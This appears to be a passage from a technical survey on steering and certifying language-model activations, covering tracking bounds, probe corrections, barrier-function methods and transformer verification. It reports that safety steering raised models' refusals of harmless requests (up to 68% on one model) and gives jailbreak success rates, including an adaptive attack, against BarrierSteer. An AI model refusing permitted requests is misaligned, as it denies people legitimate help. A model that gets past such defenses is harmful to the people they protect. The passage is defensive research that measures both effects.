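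These values show that a layer tends to write into similar directions for different prompts. They do not bound the norm of Eₖ, because the score does not depend on the input directions, the sign or the overall scale. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) both write only to the first coordinate, so their similarity is 1, but the first leaves a deviation of (1, 0) unchanged and the second maps it to zero. A and −A also score 1, as do A and 10A. The score adapts a measure from *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), in which strong coupling also requires the input directions to match.

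Bounding Eₖ requires a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to bound how much a related derivative varies across prompts. The method differentiates a hidden activation with respect to the strength of a weight change learned by fine-tuning, then averages over prompts to get a steering vector. The mean squared distance between each prompt's derivative and this average is at most D²Q²/2, where D is the largest distance between activations in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes over a region containing them. For D = 100 and Q = 0.01, the bound is 0.5.

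### Testing the bound with an estimated constant

The constants Lₖ in the tracking theorem are hard to compute, because they too must hold over a whole region. Skifstad and colleagues estimated them by running randomly chosen prompts with a controller that tracks a whole reference trajectory. In each run they calculated 2‖rₖ(δ)‖/‖δ‖² at every layer, and took the largest value as Lₖ. In 10 test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual tracking error stayed below the resulting bound at all layers. The bound became looser with adversarial prompts, and with Japanese prompts and a reference taken from programming text, but the actual error remained stable.

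This is good evidence that the theorem describes typical runs, but it is not a certificate, because the true Lₖ may be larger at an unsampled deviation.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a comparable test of how often an error bound fails when its constant is estimated. Attribution patching uses a gradient to predict how a model's output would change if one replaced an internal activation. After a second-order correction, the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where δ is the change in the activation and L₃ limits how fast the second derivative changes. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from three points along each replacement, and the resulting bound held for 95% of the tested cases on Gemma-2-2B and 82% on GPT-2. Their test concerns single output scores, so these rates do not carry over to Activation-LQR, but they show that a bound with a sampled constant can fail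 fairly often.

### Effects on toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues tested toxicity with five runs of 1,000 prompts each, using a classifier to label the continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, Mistral 7B, predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Model | Toxic outputs, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 |
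| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% → 1.12% | 7.65 → 7.89 |

In the first four models, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but text from the two smallest became considerably less fluent. On Gemma-2-2B, a simpler method called Mean-AcT reduced toxicity to 0.50% with a perplexity of 8.70, slightly better than the unsteered model's. Activation-LQR removed most of the remaining toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

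How much of the benefit comes from the Jacobians is less clear. In a separate test that used only highly toxic prompts, Skifstad and colleagues compared Activation-LQR with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, which computes each correction from the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. It tracked the same setpoints without a model of the layers. On Gemma-2-2B with λ = 1, 4.5% of outputs were toxic under the PID controller and 12.4% under Activation-LQR. At λ = 1.5, the PID controller reached 0.4%, with about as many distinct word pairs as Activation-LQR had at λ = 2.5, where 1.0% of its outputs were toxic. At λ = 2, the PID controller's text became incoherent, while Activation-LQR's remained varied and 2.4% of its outputs were toxic. For Gemma-2-2B, planning through the layers made strong settings safer to use but did not clearly improve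 the best achievable result.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score here is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised this score from 48.6 to 67.8 on Gemma-2-2B and from 55.3 to 84.7 on Qwen-2.5-32B, but the models' MMLU scores fell from 51.9 to 48.8 and from 82.8 to 75.4 respectively. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.2 to 63.6 with no loss on MMLU, but the PID controller reached 63.0. The steering vectors came from TruthfulQA answers, so part of the gain may be specific to that dataset.

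The tracking theorem concerns the strength of a feature inside the network, so it does not predict how often that feature appears in the generated text. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at the same time, with λ = 1.5 for both, football appeared in 81% of the stories and church in 27%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* argues that the steering direction may also be a poor one if the individual activation differences are poorly aligned with their mean. A controller could then reach its setpoint at every layer and still barely affect the text.

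### Other measurements of linearity

Several studies have reported that transformers are almost linear, but they measure different things. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) found a similarity of 0.99 between the activations of consecutive layers after the best linear fit. The similarity fell when they removed the residual part, because each block adds only a short vector. If that vector is a tenth as long as the activation, predicting no change leaves an error of only 1% of the activation's squared length.

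Fitting the update alone is a harder test. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that a linear map explained about 95% of the variance of the updates in every block of GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, the share rose from 17% in the first block to 93% in the last. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map left 30 to 60% of the variance in BERT's MLP outputs unexplained. Even an approximation that captures most of the variance can leave out directions that matter to the output. When Salfati kept only the 256 directions that hold 99.9% of the variance in some of GPT-2's middle layers, perplexity rose from 47 to 145.

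Salfati also replaced blocks with their linear fits. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changed the activations that the next block received, which made that block's linear fit less accurate. The tracking theorem describes the same mechanism, in which errors from earlier layers increase the remainder in later ones.

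However, a good linear fit over a dataset gives little information about the Jacobian. For x between −1 and 1, a straight line explains over 98% of the variance of x + 0.1 sin(50x), but the function's slope varies between −4 and 6. A controller based on the slope at one point would fail a short distance away.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one input with a relative error of about one in a million. It treats input-dependent factors, such as attention weights and normalisation scales, as constants during differentiation. The matrix describes that one forward pass but does not predict how the output responds to a change. For example, SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x) equals 0.731 at x = 1. Freezing the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.731, which reproduces the output exactly, but the true slope, which steering depends on, is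 0.928.

Experiments that add vectors and measure the response are more relevant. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) added vectors of increasing length to the last token at layer 7 of a GPT-2-style model. The prompt asked for the capital of Spain, and they measured the score difference between "Madrid" and "London". Over a limited range of lengths, the linear prediction was mostly within 20% of the measured effect. The sum of two vectors' separate effects was also mostly within 20% of their joint effect. Both errors grew for longer vectors, and at some other layers and tokens the response was strongly nonlinear.

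Attribution patching makes larger changes, since it replaces whole activations, and its predictions are often worse. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the predictions explained only 27% of the variance in measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the change. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the changed component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Testing one block's linearity therefore cannot show how far an operator may move an activation before the final prediction becomes unreliable.

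Attention is one source of this error. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients miss important effects when the softmax is saturated, with a weight close to 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small weight p becomes large once its score rises by about log(1/p). For p = 0.001, that is a rise of 6.9, after which the true weight is 0.5 but the linear prediction is 0.008.

Whole networks can switch in a similar way. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated between the activations of two prompts after the first layer of models such as OLMo-7B. The output hardly changed within large regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Inside a region, the Jacobian correctly predicts that adding a small vector has little effect,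 but it does not show whether a boundary is nearby. An L large enough to cover the sharp change at a boundary would greatly narrow the range in which the tracking bound shrinks.

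## Keeping activations inside a permitted set

The tracking bound depends on how well a linear model predicts each layer. A controller can avoid prediction by measuring a layer's output and then correcting it. The correction can guarantee that the activation is inside a permitted set, but it remains uncertain whether activations in that set lead to acceptable text.

### The smallest correction onto a half-space

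In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) use the simplest kind of permitted set, a half-space. At each layer, they train a linear probe, a weight vector w whose dot product with the activation x estimates how strongly the text shows an attribute such as toxicity. The permitted set contains every x for which wᵀx is at most a limit c. If x lies outside this set, the controller adds the shortest vector θ that brings wᵀx down to c.

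To find θ, split it into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The perpendicular part leaves the score unchanged and only makes θ longer, so the shortest θ is a multiple of w. Solving wᵀ(x + θ) = c then gives

θ = ((c − wᵀx)/‖w‖²) w

For w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1) and a limit of 5, the score is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The correction is −0.2 · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The new activation (1.4, 0.2) has a score of exactly 5.

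A probe often converts its score to a probability with a sigmoid, so a limit of p on the probability becomes a limit of c = ln(p/(1 − p)) on the score. A limit of 1% gives c ≈ −4.6, and the correction in the example becomes about (−1.75, −2.34), almost three times as long. An operator can also set a lower limit to keep the probability within a range.

Apart from rounding, this result is exact at the corrected layer however nonlinear the network is, because the formula uses only w and the activation the layer has already produced. It therefore needs no Jacobian. If the next layer produces another violation, the controller corrects that one too. Cheng and Amo Alonso first posed the harder problem of minimising the total correction over all layers, which requires knowing how each correction changes later activations. They then stopped accounting for those changes, so the total correction may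 be larger than necessary, though every controlled layer still satisfies its own limit.

### How often the text complied

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested control of toxicity, negative sentiment and a switch from English to Spanish on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, intervening in roughly the last two thirds of the layers. The probe scores fell within the requested range in every setting, as the formula guarantees. Separate classifiers then scored the generated text. Stricter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even the strictest did not eliminate them.

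Language was easier to control. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the continuation was in Spanish.

| Source of the English prompts | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the probe's training texts | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Program code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

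Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead. The half-space guarantee applies to every row, so it did not prevent this. The probe had learned to separate English from Spanish, and other Romance languages can apparently satisfy it too.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier function b allows curved boundaries. The permitted set consists of the states h with b(h) ≥ 0. For a system dh/dt = f(h) + g(h)u, the controller chooses an input u that satisfies

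∇b(h)ᵀ(f(h) + g(h)u) ≥ −αb(h)

where α > 0. The left side is the rate at which b changes. If α is 0.1, b may fall at a rate of up to 0.5 when it equals 5, may not fall at all when it equals 0, and must rise at a rate of at least 0.5 when it equals −5. If some u satisfies the condition at every state, b is a *control barrier function*.

The condition implies b(t) ≥ b(0)e⁻ᵅᵗ, so the set is invariant and any state outside it approaches it exponentially. The controller usually picks the permitted input that changes the system's own motion least.

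In discrete time, if b is linear, a step u from h gives b(h + u) = b(h) + ∇bᵀu, so the condition ensures that the new value is at least (1 − α)b(h). With α = 1, LiSeCo's correction is the smallest step from outside the set that meets the condition. If b is curved, the new value may be below this bound. For example, if b(h) = 1 − h² and h = 3, then b is −8 and its slope is −6. With α = 1, the smallest step that meets the condition is −1.33, which leads to h = 1.67 and b = −1.78, still outside the set.

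### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, learn curved barriers from data. They collect a model's responses to harmful requests, let a classifier label each response safe or unsafe, and record the activation of every response token at layer 20. Each token inherits the label of its whole response. Four small neural networks then map an activation h to four numbers bₖ(h). A safe activation should make all four non-negative, and an unsafe one should push at least one of them to −ε or below. The training loss is

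- Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) for a safe activation
- max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε), times a chosen weight, for an unsafe one.

Suppose there are two barriers, with values 0.5 and −0.2, and ε is 0.3. If the activation is safe, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the second barrier. If the activation is unsafe, the loss is 0.1 times the weight, because the second barrier should be −0.3 or lower.

During generation, each token counts as a time step. Let hₜ be the current token's activation and hₜ₋₁ the previous token's. If any barrier is negative at hₜ, BarrierSteer looks for the u closest to the unsteered move hₜ − hₜ₋₁ that satisfies

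∇B(hₜ)ᵀu + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0

and replaces hₜ by hₜ₋₁ + u. There is a formula for this u, so the method needs no iterative search. B combines the K barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h))

B is never larger than the smallest barrier bₖ, so if B ≥ 0, every barrier is non-negative. A large κ makes B almost equal to the smallest barrier. For barrier values of 1 and 2, B is 0.69 with κ = 1 and almost exactly 1 with κ = 10.

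If the barriers are continuously differentiable and the model hₜ − hₜ₋₁ describes the activation's motion well over one step, the update provably satisfies the barrier condition, preserves the permitted set locally, and shrinks a violation by the factor e⁻ᵅ per token. At α = 0.01, 37% of a violation could remain after 100 tokens.

The second assumption is strong. The proof evaluates the barrier at the step's starting state, but the algorithm evaluates it at hₜ and starts the step from hₜ₋₁. The half-space from the LiSeCo example, written as b(h) = 5 − 3h₁ − 4h₂, shows the difference. Let hₜ be (2, 1), where b is −5, and let α be 0.1.

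| Previous activation | Corrected activation | b after correction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1.22, −0.04) | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | (1.94, 0.92) | −4.5 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1), unchanged | −5 |

Under the theorem, the violation of 5 would fall to at most 4.52. In the last row, the unsteered move already heads towards the permitted set fast enough, so the algorithm adds nothing and the violation stays at 5. The theorem and the algorithm agree when consecutive activations are close together, but the activations of two different words can be far apart. Tran and colleagues say that one correction may not reach the set, and that the method gives no worst-case guarantee for the text.

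### Attacks, refusals and ability

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench collection and tested them on 80 others. Training used nine kinds of attack. Testing used the same nine and a tenth that adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives percentages before and after steering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
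|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The paper gives α = 0.01 for all these results, but the figures for the first three models match its separate results for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded in 73% of cases on Gemma, slightly more often than without steering, and in 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama. The fall in Qwen's mathematics score may come from the test set-up, because three other steering methods also scored 12 to 13%, and reducing the steering strength to a tenth did not change the result.

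The barriers are useful for more than deciding when to intervene. On Gemma, adding a fixed vector whenever a barrier detected an unsafe state left 18.2% of the known attacks successful, removing a fixed direction left 12.5%, and BarrierSteer left none. BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that searches for a permitted activation by gradient descent.

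Another test on Qwen combined 14 barriers, each trained on one category of harm. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. Single barriers reduced this to 4.7% on average, and the combined barrier B reduced it to 0.9%. The combined barrier used κ = 0.01, which makes it far stricter than its parts. With 14 barriers, B is non-negative only if their average value is at least ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. When all 14 are near zero, the correction's target is therefore far beyond the learned boundaries. With κ = 50, where B nearly equals the smallest barrier value, the harmful rate was 7.6%.

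Tran and colleagues attribute the advantage of a small κ to its accounting for all the categories at once. Imposing the 14 conditions separately reduced the rate to 1.8%, which supports this explanation. But much of the remaining improvement may come from a stronger push, and they report no ability scores for this test.

### Density ratios, token filters and reachability

ODESteer, a 2026 method by Zhao, Sun and colleagues, uses a barrier mainly to choose a steering direction. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) describes this barrier as the logarithm of the ratio between the densities of desired and undesired activations. The method takes several small steps along the barrier's gradient, recomputing it at each step. If both kinds of activation follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction, the gradient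 is the difference of their means everywhere, so one step is ordinary activation addition. For other distributions, the gradient depends on the current activation. Small enough steps raise the ratio, but Tran and colleagues object that ODESteer imposes no constraint on the final activation.

Other methods apply barriers to the text itself. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a filter that removes candidate tokens that would take the text past a limit, such as a toxicity threshold. In discrete time, a barrier condition would also limit how fast the text approaches the threshold. If the limit is 0.5, the current score is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the next token must leave at least half of the 0.3 margin, so the new score can be at most 0.35. No later layer can undo the filter's choice. But the filter needs a classifier that can score unfinished text, and it fails if every candidate breaks the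 rule.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also describe a method that adds one adjustable token before the prompt. Under mild technical assumptions, this makes a toxicity classifier a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights. This means a suitable input exists, but the classifier still defines what counts as toxic.

An ordinary barrier allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small modelling error can push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore enforce a minimum distance from the boundary. They prove that, in a continuous-time transformer model that includes the MLPs, the state never violates this margin if it starts at a suitable point. They tested the method in simulations of a small transformer.

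Skifstad and colleagues criticise barrier methods for responding to the current state without planning ahead. Reachability analysis addresses this by identifying the states from which the system will later enter the unsafe region, which form its *backward reachable tube*. Suppose the safety margins at four successive tokens would be 3, 2, 1 and −1. A value function that records the lowest margin from the current token onward is −1 at all four, so it gives a warning at the first token, while a threshold on the current margin gives one only at the fourth.

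*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to activations during generation. The method can halt generation, alert a person, or steer only when the trajectory approaches the unsafe region. The warning is only as reliable as the learned value function, which has to predict the rest of the generation. Skifstad and colleagues add that value-function methods need resource-intensive training, large datasets and further optimisation during generation.

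### Whether the boundary matches the property

According to Cheng and Amo Alonso, controlling an activation would also control the text if, at every possible activation, the probe's output equaled the score that the text would receive after the remaining layers have run. For a linear probe, this requires all activations with the same wᵀx to produce equally toxic text, however much they differ in other directions. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds. Even on texts like those used in training, their probes in the middle layers were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and just over 80% for sentiment.

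Normalisation causes another mismatch. With w = (3, 4) and a limit of c = 5, the activation (1, 0.5) is permitted and (2, 1) is not. RMSNorm discards length, so the next sub-layer receives nearly the same input from both. A half-space whose boundary passes through the origin (c = 0) avoids this problem, but a 1% limit on the probability does not produce one.

BarrierSteer's labels add further uncertainty because they mark the polite opening of a harmful answer as unsafe, along with everything after it. Tran and colleagues reply that finite data cannot yield a perfect barrier, that developers can add barriers for new harms, and that classifiers on hidden states already work well enough for production systems. The classifiers' performance is good evidence for detection but weaker evidence for control. A detector is applied to activations that the model produced by itself, whereas a controller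 creates new activations to satisfy the classifier, and these may lie in regions where the classifier had no training examples.

Some learned directions transfer well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a single honesty direction reduced deception in a multi-agent game and raised scores on a separate honesty test. Cheng and Amo Alonso point out that any steering method learned from data depends on how well the data represent the cases where it is used.

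### Whether later layers restore what was removed

Suppose the activation stores the same feature in two coordinates and the probe reads only the first. Setting the first to zero satisfies the probe's constraint, but a later layer can copy the feature back from the second. Attention can also retrieve it from earlier tokens that the controller did not correct.

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared control at different layers for the switch to Spanish, again measuring the average probability of Spanish text.

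| Controlled layers | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last layer only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| All from layer 8 | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |

Correcting many layers may work better because it removes the feature again if later layers restore it, and because it lets later layers process the corrected activations. Restoration cannot explain the poor result for the last layer, since only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow it. A correction there never enters the keys and values that later tokens attend to, and no layers remain to process it.

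LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and after English prompts the model sometimes generated several tokens before switching to Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend it for preventing unwanted attributes rather than recovering from them. BarrierSteer corrects only layer 20, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that later layers and token sampling can still produce unsafe text from an activation that appeared safe.

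### Whether the constraints are compatible

The limits at different layers cannot conflict if the controller may add any vector after each layer. LiSeCo's formula gives a new correction whatever effect the previous one had, as long as w is not zero.

Two limits at the same layer can conflict. For instance, no activation can score both at most 5 and at least 6 on the same probe. When two probes are almost parallel, an activation that satisfies both limits may exist but be far from the current one. For example, with the limits x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1 + 0.1x₂, the point (0, 0) already satisfies the first and needs a correction of length just under 1 to satisfy the second alone. The nearest point that satisfies both is (0, −10), which requires a correction of length 10.

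BarrierSteer's one-step condition always has a solution if the gradient of its combined barrier is not zero. The permitted set could still be empty, or contain only activations that the model would not normally produce. Singh and colleagues prove that a safe input exists only under explicit conditions on the classifier and on how inputs affect the state.

### Whether the activation stays in its usual range

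Smaller corrections should disturb the model less, and LiSeCo makes no correction when the activation is already inside the permitted set. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* supports selective correction. In its tests on two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, steering only the tokens on the wrong side of a learned boundary preserved general abilities better than steering every token.

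Even LiSeCo's shortest corrections can harm the text if they come too early in the network. When Cheng and Amo Alonso extended control from the later layers to all layers, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 21.5 on Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 on Mistral, although it hardly changed on Gemma. Strong barrier corrections can do more damage. Tran and colleagues present BarrierSteer's α as an adjustable trade-off between safety and usefulness, but on Ministral, raising α only from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the average GSM8K math score from 62.6% to 10.3% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 68%.

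The shortest vector is also not necessarily the least disruptive one, because models use some directions more than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, weight the cost of a change by the activations' second-moment matrix M, the average of xxᵀ. If the cost is θᵀMθ, the best correction to a half-space is

θ = ((c − wᵀx)/(wᵀM⁻¹w)) M⁻¹w

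With M = diag(4, 1), the correction in the first example changes from (−0.6, −0.8) to about (−0.21, −1.10). It still brings the score to exactly 5 but changes the heavily used first coordinate much less. Nguyen and colleagues report more precise control and less damage to unrelated tasks. However, this weighting does not keep activations within their usual range. The new correction moves the second coordinate by more than its typical size of 1.

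## Certified worst-case bounds

Barriers constrain activations only at the layers where the controller acts. Neural-network verification bounds what the later layers can output from those activations. A verifier takes a set of inputs and computes a certificate, which is a provable upper bound on the output over the whole set. The certificate is *sound* if it is never below the true worst case, and its *gap* is how far it exceeds that worst case. Verifiers account for the set's location as well as its size, whereas a global Lipschitz constant is the same for every location.

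### Bounding a small network

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₁ and x₂ can represent the strengths at which an operator adds two steering vectors. The network's largest possible output is 2, which occurs whenever x₁ = 1.

*Interval bound propagation* passes a lower and an upper limit from each operation to the next. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs therefore output at most 2 and 1, so the bound on their sum is 3. They cannot reach these maxima together, because the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = 0, but the method does not track this dependence.

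*Linear bound propagation* keeps a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of two limits. The first ReLU never receives a negative input, so it changes nothing. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 1)/2. Hence

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces each layer's values with linear functions of the previous layer's values until only the inputs remain.

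The lower line can be αt for any α between 0 and 1, because αt never exceeds ReLU(t). The standard method, CROWN, picks α by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN searches for the value that gives the tightest final bound. If the output were ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ − x₂), α = 1 would give an upper bound of 3, but α = 0.5 would give the exact maximum of 2. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two international verification competitions. Their implementation, Luna, cannot yet verify a transformer because it does not support softmax, products of two varying quantities or layer normalisation.

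A *zonotope* describes a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an independent number between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Linear layers transform this description exactly, and the second ReLU adds a new number e₃ for its approximation error. The output is 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which is again at most 2.5. Athavale and colleagues use an error term twice as wide and get a bound of 3.

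*Branch-and-bound* splits the set where the approximation is poor. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₁. Both are at most 2. One split gives the exact maximum here, but 30 undecided ReLUs could require about a billion cases. Verifiers therefore choose their splits carefully and discard every part that already satisfies the property.

Questions about steering often concern how a steered run differs from an unsteered one. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 and steering raises it by 0.1. Bounding each run separately shows only that the output changes by between −1 and 1.1, although the real change is between 0 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues avoid this loss of precision by also computing a zonotope for the difference between two runs of the same network. Their tool handles up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous state of the art,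 but it does not support attention.

### Softmax, products and normalisation

Attention multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, and in both cases both factors can vary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed to be the first verifier for transformers. It places every product between two planes. For example, if q lies between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4, then

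2q + k − 2 ≤ qk ≤ 4q + k − 4

At the midpoint (2, 3), the product is 6 and the planes give 5 and 7. Halving both intervals would cut this error to a quarter. However, each score in a GPT-2 head is a sum of 64 such products, and their errors add up.

The verifier splits softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. It bounds each exponential above by a chord and below by a tangent. Shi and colleagues removed the variance-dependent terms from the model's layer normalisation, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. Their certificates therefore do not cover the division by the standard deviation that makes normalisation nonlinear.

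They trained small classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative, then computed how far one word's vector can move without changing the label. The table gives average Euclidean distances for ten Yelp reviews. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label.

| Layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest verdict-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
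| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

As the network gets deeper, the distance to the nearest word that changes its prediction stays almost the same, but the distance certified by linear bounds falls by 85%. Accumulated approximation error probably explains most of this fall, although a vector that matches no word might change the prediction at a shorter distance than any real word does. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT because no method at the time could verify it tightly.

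Later work tightened the bounds on softmax. The zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues (2021) writes an attention weight as 1/(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s₁)), which avoids one multiplication, and requires the weights to sum to one. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear bounds with curved ones that convex optimisation can still handle. For example, suppose two scores differ by at most 2. When they are equal, the true weight is 0.5, the linear bounds allow 0.21 to 0.91, and the best curved bounds allow 0.32 to 0.67.

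*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a tool that extends branching to products, divisions and exponentials. They tested it on image transformers with one or two layers, trained to resist attacks, and let every colour value change by up to 1/255. After they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that an attack could break, 300 cases remained across four models. GenBaB verified 242 of them within five minutes each, the same tool without branching verified 22, and the zonotope verifier verified 2. Branching on the ReLUs alone verified 235, so splitting the operations specific to attention added only seven.

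### The worst case for one attention head

None of these verifiers guarantees how large its gap is. When one fails to certify a model, the developer cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Masoud Ataei proves such a guarantee for a single attention head. The problem is to find

p* = max cᵀ Σⱼ aⱼ(z) N zⱼ

Each normalised token zⱼ may vary within its own set, usually a ball or a box. The aⱼ are the attention weights at one position, N combines the head's value and output matrices, and c is a fixed vector that turns the head's output into one number. If c is a steering direction, p* is the most the head can add in that direction. If c is the difference between the output-matrix rows for two tokens, p* bounds the head's direct contribution to the difference between the two tokens' scores, with the scale of the final normalisation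 held fixed.

Softmax alone does not make this problem hard. If every score can vary freely within an interval and the values cᵀNzⱼ are fixed, the worst case sets the scores of the keys with the highest values to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. Sorting the values and trying each cutoff finds this case. With values of 3, 1 and 0 and scores between −1 and 1, raising only the first score gives an output of 2.47, while raising the first two gives 1.87.

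The difficulty comes from the query–key product. If each entry of two tokens can vary between −1 and 1, and one of the tokens supplies the query, the score contains a term uᵀQw, where u and w are the two tokens' displacements and Q is a matrix. This term reaches its maximum with every entry at −1 or 1, so finding the maximum means choosing a sign for each entry, and the best sign for each entry of u depends on the signs in w. Ataei shows that these choices can encode the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. That problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most researchers believe none exists. Deciding whether p* exceeds a given number is therefore NP-hard too, even with two tokens and fixed values.

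Approximation can be just as hard. If the score between the two tokens ranges over an interval whose length is between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst heads, and trained heads may be easier. The proofs also rely on the tokens ranging over boxes. For two tokens in balls centred at zero, again with fixed values, the largest score is easy to compute, but the general case for balls remains open.

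### Exact answers when the query is fixed

If the token that supplies the query does not move, each score depends on only one varying token. The output is a weighted average of the values hⱼ = cᵀNzⱼ, and it exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term now involves a single token, so one can maximise the terms separately. Then p* is the value of λ at which these maxima sum to zero.

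In one example, a fixed key has score 0 and value 0, and a moving key has score u and value 2 − u, where u lies between −1 and 1. At λ = 1, the fixed key contributes −1 and the moving key contributes exp(u)(1 − u), which reaches its maximum of 1 at u = 0. The maximum sum is zero, so the exact worst case is 1.

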